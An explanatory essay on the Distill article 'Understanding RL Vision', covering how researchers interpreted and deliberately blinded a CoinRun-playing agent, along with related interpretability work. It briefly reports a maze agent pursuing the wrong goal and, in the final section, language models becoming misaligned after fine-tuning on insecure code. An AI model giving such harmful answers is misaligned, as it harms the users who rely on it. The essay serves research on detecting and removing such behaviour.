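# "Understanding RL Vision": what was gained by interpreting a game-playing agent

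## The game, the agent and the question

"Understanding RL Vision" is a 2020 article by Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah in Distill, an online journal of machine learning research. It examines a neural network that learned to play a simple video game, CoinRun, by trial and error. Hilton and his colleagues worked out which objects on the screen the network detects (coins, buzzsaws, enemies and a few others) and how each detection raises or lowers its estimate of success. They used this analysis to explain several of the network's failures step by step, and found moments when it detected an object that was not there. They also edited its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to make one version blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. These edits were meant to make the network play worse, as a check on the analysis. They fixed none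 of its failures, although a common description of the article wrongly presents them as repairs.

### Learning to play CoinRun

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a program by reward. The program, called the agent, repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action, and occasionally receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tended to lead to reward become more likely.

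*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built at OpenAI to measure how well such agents cope with levels they have never played. It is a platform game like Sonic, but much simpler. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin is always at the far right, which later turned out to be a flaw in the training. Walls, boxes to climb on, chasms with lava at the bottom, fixed buzzsaws, and enemies that move left and right stand in between. A level ends when the character takes the coin, dies by touching a hazard, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Taking the coin gives a fixed reward and nothing else earns or loses any, so the only penalty for dying is missing that reward.

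At every step the agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, and picks one of nine actions. Six move the character left, right, down, up or along one of the two upward diagonals. The other three do nothing, and two of these are left over from a version of the controls that also served other games. A still image does not show how fast the character is moving, which the agent needs to know to time a jump, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner. The shade of one runs from black (full speed to the left) to white (full speed to the right), and the other does the same for falling and rising. Cobbe and colleagues also tried giving the agent several frames at once, or a memory, and found that the agent learned fastest with the painted squares.

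From each image the network computes two outputs. The policy gives a probability to each of the nine actions, and the next move is a random draw from those probabilities, so even a good agent now and then draws a bad move. The value function estimates how much reward is still to come. In the standard definition, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, also use, the value of a state x under a given policy is

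V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over the ways the game might go, rₜ is the reward t steps ahead, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. CoinRun has only one reward, so most of this falls away. If the coin counts as 1, a run that reaches it after T steps contributes γ to the power T, and a run that never reaches it contributes nothing. Hilton and colleagues set γ at 0.999. A coin that the agent is certain to take in 50 steps is then worth about 0.95, and one that is 500 steps away about 0.61; according to Cobbe and colleagues, a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps for a level. The value function is thus roughly the chance of completing the level, marked down somewhat for distance.

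A trained agent uses only its policy to choose moves and doesn't need the value function. But the value function is more convenient than the policy for interpreting the agent, because its output is a single number that should rise when the coin comes into view and fall when the character is about to land on a buzzsaw.

### Why the levels are random

CoinRun uses procedural generation, meaning that a program builds each level at random from a set of rules. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. A single number, the seed, determines the entire level, and there are 2³² seeds, so an agent can play a new level in almost every attempt.

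An agent that plays the same few levels over and over can collect its reward by memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues measured how far this goes. With the stronger of the two network designs they compared across training sets of different sizes, an agent that trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. Training on 500 levels brought the figure for new levels to 80%, and at 4,000 the gap had shrunk to about two points. An agent that got a fresh level each time completed 98%, whether in training or in testing. The follow-up benchmark Procgen extended the idea to 16 games, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports heavy overfitting in most of them when agents train on 500 levels. (Hilton and colleagues used the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version.)

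Because the levels are random, the agent cannot memorize routes and has to pick out coins and hazards wherever they appear. Random levels therefore help with interpretation, since a network that can do this is likely to contain something that a person can recognize as a coin detector. The layout changes from level to level, but the drawings of the objects and the physics of the game stay the same.

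### A network designed for reading

The agent's network begins with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches each grid. The output is a stack of maps called channels, and each number in a map is an activation. The first layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32 each, with pooling steps between layers to shrink the maps. The convolutional layers are followed by dense layers, in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, and their output is no longer a map. Two of these have 256 and 512 units. The final layer has ten units, one for the value function and nine for the policy.

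The network has no memory, so it bases each decision on a single image. Hilton and colleagues chose this design so that they would never have to visualize several frames together. It makes their job easier because everything that bears on a decision is in one picture, but it also means the agent can't take account of a hazard that has moved out of sight behind another object.

Training took about 2 billion steps of play, roughly eight times as many as in the main experiments of Cobbe and colleagues. The training algorithm was PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing to gather data and updating the policy on those data, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes in any one update. By the end of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

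Hilton and colleagues did not design the network from scratch. They started from the one that Espeholt and colleagues had used in IMPALA, a system for training agents on many machines at once, and changed it to make it easier to interpret:

- They removed the residual connections, shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, so that all information has to pass through every layer.
- They made the pooling windows sit side by side without overlapping. Overlap leaves a grid-like pattern in the gradients, the measures of how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and several interpretation methods depend on gradients.
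- They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each window, with a smoother rule that combines all of them.
- They used fewer convolutional layers and more dense ones, to leave room for processing that is not visual.

Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to Hilton and colleagues to make the most difference. (Espeholt and colleagues count 15 convolutional layers in their large network where Hilton and colleagues count 12.) In a deeper network, the object detectors are spread over several layers and mixed with features that are hard to interpret. With only five layers, the detectors gathered in the third, called layer 2b, and nearly all of the article's analysis concerns that layer. Hilton and colleagues offer this as an impression, without a measured comparison, but others have adopted the design. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*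 used the five-layer network on Heist, a game in which the agent must collect three keys in a fixed order to reach a gem, and the smaller network still mastered it.

The redesign affects how far the results generalize. The smaller network seemed to need larger batches of experience to match the original's performance, so the authors ran four times as many copies of the game in parallel. Cobbe and colleagues had also found that a larger version of the IMPALA network coped better with new CoinRun levels. The tidy layer of object detectors is therefore partly a result of the authors designing for it. A network that someone else designed purely for performance would probably be harder to interpret.

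### Earlier work on Atari agents

Most earlier attempts to interpret game-playing agents used Atari games, which have a fixed design. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made saliency videos. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time, measured how much the agent's output changed, and coloured the regions that mattered. They also trained agents to copy an expert, with the expert's next move encoded in a few pixels at the top of the screen. These agents played like normal ones, but the videos showed them relying on the hint. Of 31 students asked which of two agents had the more robust strategy, 36% picked the normal agent after watching plain video and 58% after also seeing the saliency video.

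Another approach was to synthesize an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reported mixed results with this method. In the submarine game Seaquest, it produced recognizable submarines and seabed for one agent but nothing interpretable for another. Searching real game images for the patches that most activated a unit worked better, and confirmed that one unit responded to submarines. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) found that the usual synthesis methods produced images unlike anything in the game, so they trained a second network to generate plausible game screens and searched among those.

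Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) then objected sharply to how researchers were using saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, they collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that relied on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested a favourite example from Breakout, where agents often open a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, as though the agent were aiming at it, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to another part of the wall, the saliency did not move with it. They concluded that the maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the game. The weight edits in the CoinRun study are a similar test, but they intervene in the network.

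### What "useful" could mean

Hilton and colleagues said they took on the project because they expected RL to play a part in increasingly influential AI systems, and wanted people to be able to scrutinize those systems and understand how they might fail. They also wanted a testing ground for interpretability techniques. CoinRun suited this purpose because changing the number of levels is enough to push an agent towards memorizing or towards general skill.

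The first reason has become more important since 2020, because developers now use RL to train language models to reason. In an experiment similar in spirit to the CoinRun work, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and examined their internal representations at each stage to find out whether the models were learning to reason or merely adapting to surface features of the prompt.

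Researchers still dispute whether this kind of knowledge is useful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace modern work on the internal mechanisms of networks to a series of papers by Olah and others in Distill, and build their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They are unsure whether current methods can address the failures that matter most. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a demanding standard, under which an insight is actionable if it guides decisions that serve a purpose outside interpretability research. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish between fixing known problems, detecting faulty mechanisms behind good outputs, and predicting problems before they arise.

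Distinguishing four meanings of "useful" helps with a single case like CoinRun, because success in one sense is weak evidence of success in another.

- Explaining a known failure. Greydanus and colleagues had a Ms. Pac-Man agent that played badly, and their saliency maps suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts. They then noticed that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero, where a human would take it as a loss. The danger here is a plausible story that nobody checks.
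- Predicting the effect of an intervention. The researcher states in advance what a change to the game or the network will do, makes the change, and looks. The Breakout tunnel failed such a test. Passing one is good evidence that the analysis has found a real cause, though the agent need not be any better for it. The CoinRun edits belong under this heading.
- Finding an unknown failure. Rupprecht and colleagues noticed from their generated screens that a Seaquest agent seemed indifferent to low oxygen, then let it play and saw that it mostly died of suffocation. They admit that a patient search through 10,000 ordinary game frames could have turned up the same flaw, so the gain was in time.
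- Repairing a failure. The agent has to perform better after a change that the analysis suggested, without losing its other abilities. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which strengthening a language model's internal features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved its performance on examples that needed them. Orgad and colleagues would also ask whether the repair beats ordinary remedies such as further training.

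## How the authors found what the agent detects

Hilton and colleagues had to know which objects the network responds to before they could explain a failure or plan an edit. The standard tool for this, feature visualization, failed on CoinRun, so they searched real game images instead. They then measured how much each detected object contributed to the value function.

### Synthesized images showed only clouds

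Feature visualization produces example images that show what a part of a network responds to. The usual version starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit. It works well on GoogLeNet, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but on the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour. The two networks gave comparable pictures only in the first layer, which works directly on the pixels.

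Hilton and colleagues tried a number of remedies:

- They shifted the image at random between steps, by more and by less than before, so that only patterns that survive a shift would remain.
- The clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or cyan, so they penalized strong activations in the first layer. The extreme patches shrank, but the pictures became no clearer.
- They changed the target. Instead of a single channel they tried combinations of channels, and also "caricatures", which exaggerate the network's response to a real frame.
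- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated drawings, added noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it.

None of this noticeably improved the results. The authors attribute this to CoinRun requiring very little visual ability. The game has only a handful of drawings, so a network can recognize a coin or a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of coloured pixels. This shortcut works on images from the game but behaves unpredictably on all others, and an optimizer that can change any pixel soon produces images the game never would.

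Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found the same problem in a different kind of CoinRun network, which takes two consecutive frames and predicts the reward (10 for reaching the coin, otherwise 0). Images synthesized to maximize the prediction tended to show sharp, high-contrast shapes that turned from pink in the first frame to cyan in the second, with no sensible picture of the character reaching the coin. The network predicted an average reward of 700 for them. Filan also started from real frames with a predicted reward of about 10. Eight steps of optimization raised the prediction for one of them to 50, and the only visible change was a fuzzy patch around the character and the coin. After 128 steps, the prediction was 1,401 and the image looked like random pixels. Predictions this far outside the possible range fit Hilton and colleagues' explanation, though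 Filan's networks had a different task and design.

### Searching the agent's own games

Hilton and colleagues instead looked for real frames that activate the network strongly. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and recorded the activations of layer 2b, the third convolutional layer. At each position in each frame, the layer outputs 32 numbers, one per channel.

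They then reduced the 32 channels to a smaller set of directions with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Put all the numbers in a table M, with one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel. NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. Because W and H have no negative entries, directions can only add to one another, which tends to produce parts that make sense separately. The method suits this layer because its activations are never negative. It also ignores where on the screen each row of activations came from.

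For each direction, Hilton and colleagues displayed dataset examples, the patches of real frames where it was strongest. They labelled 16 directions by hand, including ones for coins, buzzsaws, steps, the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes and the edges of the screen. (Some first-layer filters in the Atari agents that Such and colleagues examined also detected screen edges, apparently as landmarks.) A few labels are less clear-cut. One direction responds to a "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", another responds to the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen, and one label ends in a question mark.

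Because the character and the velocity squares always appear in the same places, a direction can respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen. To find such cases, Hilton and colleagues made a second version that takes each screen position in turn and shows the frame that activates the direction most strongly there. For the coin direction, the left half of the picture is almost blank, since coins never appear there. But the top left corner shows white squares, which means the direction also responds when the character is moving right at full speed.

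Relying on real images is probably only a small limitation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly activate a unit in one of nine image-recognition networks, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Real images helped people more than synthesized ones for every network. With real images, people were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the new images produced less extreme activations.

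Dataset examples have the same weakness in CoinRun, because they show only what activates a direction most strongly. Hilton later pointed to the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature, which often fires on platforms with no buzzsaw. All its dataset examples contain a buzzsaw, so someone who saw only those would think it detected just buzzsaws.

### Dividing the value function among the activations

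A network can detect an object and make no use of it. To find out which detections matter, Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides an output of the network among the activations that produced it. They split the value function into two stages at layer 2b:

V(x) = F(A(x))

Here x is the image, A computes the activations of layer 2b, and F is the rest of the network. A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it. This uses the gradient only at the activations' final values, although the gradient may be quite different between zero and those values.

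Integrated gradients, the method they chose, averages the gradient along the whole way:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The factor α scales all activations together from zero to their actual values, ∇F is the list of gradients, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own averaged gradient. The parts add up to exactly V(x) − F(0), because F(αA(x)) changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of each activation times its gradient, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F.

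Suppose a toy network has two activations, a and b, and output F(a, b) = ab. At a = 2 and b = 3 the output is 6, and at zero it is 0. The gradient is b for the first activation and a for the second, so the simple method assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to the first and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second. These sum to 12, twice the real output. Integrated gradients uses the average gradients along the straight path from zero, where they are 3α and 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The averages are 1.5 and 1, so the attributions are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 1 × 3 = 3, which sum to 6.

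Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. This introduces a small error (in the toy network each share would be 3.3), so the sum is exact only in theory. They also chose the baseline, F(0), which is the value estimate when layer 2b is entirely inactive. It happens to be of the same order as the average estimate, so attributions can be read, roughly, as reasons why the value estimate is higher or lower than usual.

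### The interface

Hilton and colleagues then applied NMF again, to the attributions instead of the activations. Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so they split the positive and negative parts into separate rows.

Many of the 16 directions from activations describe scenery such as walls and platform ends. When the authors reduced the attributions to four directions, those directions described buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Using attributions leaves out objects that are common on the screen but hardly affect the forecast.

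With both versions, most directions lay close to a single channel. NMF was therefore mainly selecting channels that already corresponded to objects, a sign of how orderly this layer is. Researchers have since applied related methods to messier networks. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) used SNMF, a relative of NMF, on three language models and extracted 100 to 400 directions from their activity on 200 generated sentences that illustrate 20 known concepts.

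The interface displays all of this. Each direction has a colour, and a few dataset examples serve as its legend. Next to the game image, one panel shows positive attribution, or "good news", and another shows negative attribution, or "bad news". A coin ahead typically appears as a coloured circle in the first panel, and an approaching enemy typically appears as one in the second. The user can play back a whole run of the game with a timeline, the network's outputs and the action it sampled at each step. The same calculation works for any output, so the user can also check which objects made the policy favour a jump.

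The saliency maps from earlier work on Atari show which parts of the screen an agent is sensitive to. This interface also shows what the network detects there and whether that raises or lowers the forecast.

### Where the attributions behave strangely

In one frame that Hilton and colleagues analysed, ten of well over a thousand pairs of position and direction account for more than 80% of the attribution. They suspect this is also due to the pixel shortcuts, because only a few positions need to respond if a few pixels are enough to identify an object. The interface spreads each attribution over neighbouring positions so that strong ones take up more space, though this makes their locations somewhat less precise.

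The signs are a more serious problem. Coins usually have positive attribution and enemies negative, but in the same frame, the buzzsaw feature has positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. The authors' best guess is that the network cannot separate the contributions of things that always occur together. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value function should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the right total in every level it has played, so training does not favor either. But in the second case the interface would show negative attribution for the wall, even though a wall at the end of the level is harmless. The two networks would also give different estimates if a coin appeared without a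 wall, with the first rising by 1% and the second by 3%.

So an attribution can correctly describe the network's arithmetic and still mislead a person about what an object means for the agent. It also describes only the combinations that occur in the frames studied, which mattered when other researchers moved the coin.

Unusual frames are also hard to interpret. In one, the network detected a buzzsaw that was not there, and most features had large positive and negative attributions at the same time. Much of the attribution in such frames also falls outside the NMF directions, and the interface shows it as a "residual". This may be because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare ones hardly influence the directions. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the rest of what happens in these frames. This gap matters because unusual frames are the ones that someone looking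 for failures most wants to understand.

### The diversity hypothesis

Layer 2b locates objects, and CoinRun randomizes how those objects are arranged. The other layers, which deal with the game's fixed drawings and rules, were much harder to interpret. The layers below 2b seem to have memorized colour patterns, and the layers above it combine objects in ways the authors could not decipher.

This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They argue for "only if" because people can interpret only fairly general features, and a network trained on data with little variety can memorize instead of learning such features. The "if" is looser because a feature must also be relevant to the task, but they expect that variety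 is usually what is missing.

To test this, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each size. Two researchers then rated the eight features that the interface found in each network on whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

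| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, but the two trained on 100 levels completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels. Their value functions rose smoothly through each level, as if they had memorized how many steps remained, and their features focused on irrelevant background objects.

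The overall trend is strong, but the ratings dip between 100 and 1,000 training levels, even though performance on unseen levels improves. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, the first researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the second only 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average at 100 levels would be about 9% and the dip would disappear. Such a large disagreement also shows how subjective the ratings were.

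Hilton and colleagues list other flaws. They hid the number of levels from the raters, but a rater could guess it from the smoothness of the value function. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear to them, which favours the trend. The rating criterion is another problem. A feature that reliably detects a background object is easy to interpret, but it scored badly because the background should not matter. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a network responds to what matters in the game, and a network that does will naturally perform better on new levels.

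The authors call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their attempt at feature visualization also counts somewhat against it, because the synthesized images stayed as cloudy as before even though randomly generated drawings added variety at the level of pixels. They suggest that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires. If the network can still solve the task with simple shortcuts, new drawings will not force it to learn anything more general.

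### Later evidence

Later work bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. The most recent paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), compared six image networks. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and four were general-purpose "foundation" models, which learn from much larger collections. People looked at examples of a feature and then clicked where they thought it would fire in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the larger labelled-photograph network scored 86, and the four foundation models, which are similar in size, scored between 71 and 80. Zimmermann and colleagues had already found no practical gain in interpretability when they compared networks trained on 1 million and on 400 million images.

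These results may be compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that the data be varied enough, not that more variety always make features more interpretable. A million photographs may be well past that point, and CoinRun's own ratings stop rising after 30,000 levels. The compared networks also differ in how they learned, not just in their data. In addition, Colin and colleagues found a fault in the test that Zimmermann and colleagues used. People scored 60% on one network even when the reference images gave them almost no useful information, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer.

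In the 2026 study, interpretability did correlate with locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a small area of the image. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between locality and the clicking score was 0.91. CoinRun's features are extremely local, which could be part of why people can interpret them, whether or not random levels also play a role. The study also suggests that people who label features by hand can be misled by their own confidence, since participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking test.

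The "only if" half has some support from very small networks. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which Carter and Olah from the CoinRun study worked on, reports that toy models stored individual data points when trained on small datasets and general features when trained on large ones. The hypothesis assumes this mechanism, but the experiment varied the amount of data, not its variety at different levels of abstraction.

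The evidence from game-playing networks is less clear. Filan's reward networks learned from almost 10,000 runs of CoinRun, yet simple linear models could not accurately predict the distance between the character and the coin from their activations, even though the networks needed almost no other information. Such and colleagues found their submarine detector in an agent for Seaquest, which has no random levels, but found no such unit in agents that learned the same game by evolutionary methods. Submarines appear in many places on the Seaquest screen, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that the game is diverse enough at the level of objects. That argument is hard to assess because nobody has precisely defined "diverse enough", "level of abstraction" or even "interpretable feature". Hilton and colleagues list these definitions among their open questions.

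## Explaining failures and editing the network

The finished agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues replayed some of these failures in their interface, step by step, and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three cases:

- An enemy walks in front of a buzzsaw while the character is in mid-air. With the buzzsaw covered, the agent steers too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappears it is too late to avoid it.
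- The agent stands on a box and presses down, apparently to delay a jump. In CoinRun, pressing down straight after up cancels a jump, but down also makes the character step off a box. The character steps off and lands on an enemy.
- The agent jumps towards a platform, which then slips below the bottom edge of the image. Having lost sight of it, the agent doesn't move far enough to the right and misses it.

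The agent failed with the covered buzzsaw and the lost platform because it has no memory, and Hilton and colleagues found the same cause behind many of its failures. Bad luck in the random sampling of moves often contributed too, since a single bad move above a hazard can make the agent fail.

Hilton and colleagues call these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. All of them come from ordinary generated levels like the ones the agent trained on. The authors also did not confirm the explanations by removing the supposed cause, for instance by replaying the first level without the enemy or training a version of the agent with a memory. The memory explanation is still fairly strong, because the network sees only the current image. But it remains a guess that the agent would have steered differently if the buzzsaw had been in view.

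### Detecting objects that were not there

To find errors that did not necessarily cost the agent a level, Hilton and colleagues searched for steps with surprising outcomes. They used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a formula that had already served in training. It starts from the surprise at a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

This is the reward plus the new value estimate, minus the old estimate. GAE then adds up the surprises from step t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

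Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.999 and λ at 0.95, each further step counts about 5% less than the one before. An unusually high or low total means either that something unexpected happened in the game or that the network's estimate was wrong. Suppose the value estimate jumps from 95% to 98% for one frame and then falls back. In the total for the frame before the jump, the rise and the fall nearly cancel. The total for the jump frame includes only the fall, so that frame stands out.

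The search found two hallucinations, frames in which the network detected an object that was not in the image. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, as a coin. In the other, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but the false one caused most of the drop.

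Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour. Both fit the idea that the network recognizes objects from small arrangements of coloured pixels, but Hilton and colleagues again report no direct test of this, such as repainting the background. The false buzzsaw is less certain, since most features in that frame had large attributions in both directions.

### Blinding the agent on purpose

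Editing the network is a stricter test of the analysis. If the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting its other skills.

Let a be the 32 activations at one position of layer 2b, and v the direction that the interface labels "buzzsaw". The part of a that lies along v is v(vᵀa)/‖v‖². Subtracting it gives

a − v(vᵀa)/‖v‖² = Pa, with P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

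where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Nothing of v remains in Pa, because vᵀPa = vᵀa − vᵀa = 0.

Hilton and colleagues built this projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer. At each point of that layer's 5 by 5 grid, a 32 by 32 matrix K turns the incoming activations a into Kᵀa. They replaced K with PK. Since P is symmetric, the edited layer computes Kᵀ(Pa), as if the buzzsaw direction were missing from its input.

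A toy layer with three channels shows the effect. Let v = (3, 1, 0), so ‖v‖² = 10 and

P = [0.1, −0.3, 0; −0.3, 0.9, 0; 0, 0, 1]

with semicolons between the rows. A patch with activations (3, 1, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5): the buzzsaw pattern disappears and the third channel is untouched. If a unit in the next layer has weights (−2, 1, 0.5), its original response to this patch is −6 + 1 + 2.5 = −2.5. The edit changes its weights to (−0.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the response becomes −1.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 2.5, which is just the contribution of the third channel. There can be side effects. A patch with activations (0, 2, 5) becomes (−0.6, 1.8, 5), so anything else that relied on the second channel is slightly disturbed. In the real network this mattered little, because each direction lay close to a single channel. The edit therefore came close to cutting all of the next layer's connections from one channel.

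"Understanding RL Vision" tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each hazard.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
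| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit raised buzzsaw deaths from 37 levels to 1,276 and barely changed deaths from enemies. The other edit raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 16 levels to 469 and had no effect on buzzsaw deaths. It also raised deaths from right-moving enemies from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can turn around, so an enemy that the agent failed to detect while it was moving left may be moving right when they collide. The removed direction may also have helped detect right-moving enemies, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

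This is good causal evidence because the analysis correctly predicted which hazard each edit would make deadly. Each edit also serves as a control for the other. If the projections had just damaged the network in general, deaths from every hazard should have gone up both times.

The blindness was only partial, however. Making the buzzsaws invisible shows what happens when the agent has no visual information about them at all, and the edit produced only part of that effect:

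(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

So the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The design of the network narrows down where they are. No connection bypasses layer 2b, so the remaining information must pass through that layer in directions other than v. One candidate is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The authors briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond about 50% without harming other abilities. (The 39% is a share of the extra deaths, not of the detectors. A faint remaining signal might be enough to avoid many buzzsaws.)

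The edits did not repair any of the agent's failures. The buzzsaw edit made the agent lose 13% of levels instead of 0.7%, as intended. A projection only removes information, so it could not have given the agent a memory or shown it a platform below the screen. It might have prevented the false buzzsaw, but the agent would then have missed many real ones. Hilton and colleagues list as an open question whether editing can improve models "rather than merely degrading them".

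### Steering a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored the cheese and walked competently towards the corner, a fault known as goal misgeneralization. In test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time.

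The team examined 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They then changed activations as the network ran, leaving its weights alone. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The team measured this effect by the average probability of each move on the direct path to a target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Placing real cheese on the target worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese, just as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

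They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese when the agent is at its starting square. Mini and colleagues found, across 100 mazes, that subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to head there when added, but no less likely when subtracted. The only edits that worked were therefore those that made the fault worse, by reducing the agent's interest in the cheese or increasing its interest in the corner.

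Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, early on gave a 70% probability that adding and subtracting such vectors would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun. He lowered this to 40% in early March 2023, because buzzsaws move across the agent's field of view, and raised it to 60% a few days later after further results. A cheese vector usually transfers to another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, whereas the projection in CoinRun works at every position in the image. The maze results don't settle the forecast, because they come from a different game and measure choices at a fork instead of deaths.

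### Removing a concept during training

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used a projection like the one in the CoinRun edit, but during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They identified directions in a language model's activations that represented an unwanted concept and projected them out at every step, so that the model had to learn the task without them. One problem they addressed was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the method reduced misaligned answers by an order of magnitude, but finding the directions required a model that had already become misaligned.

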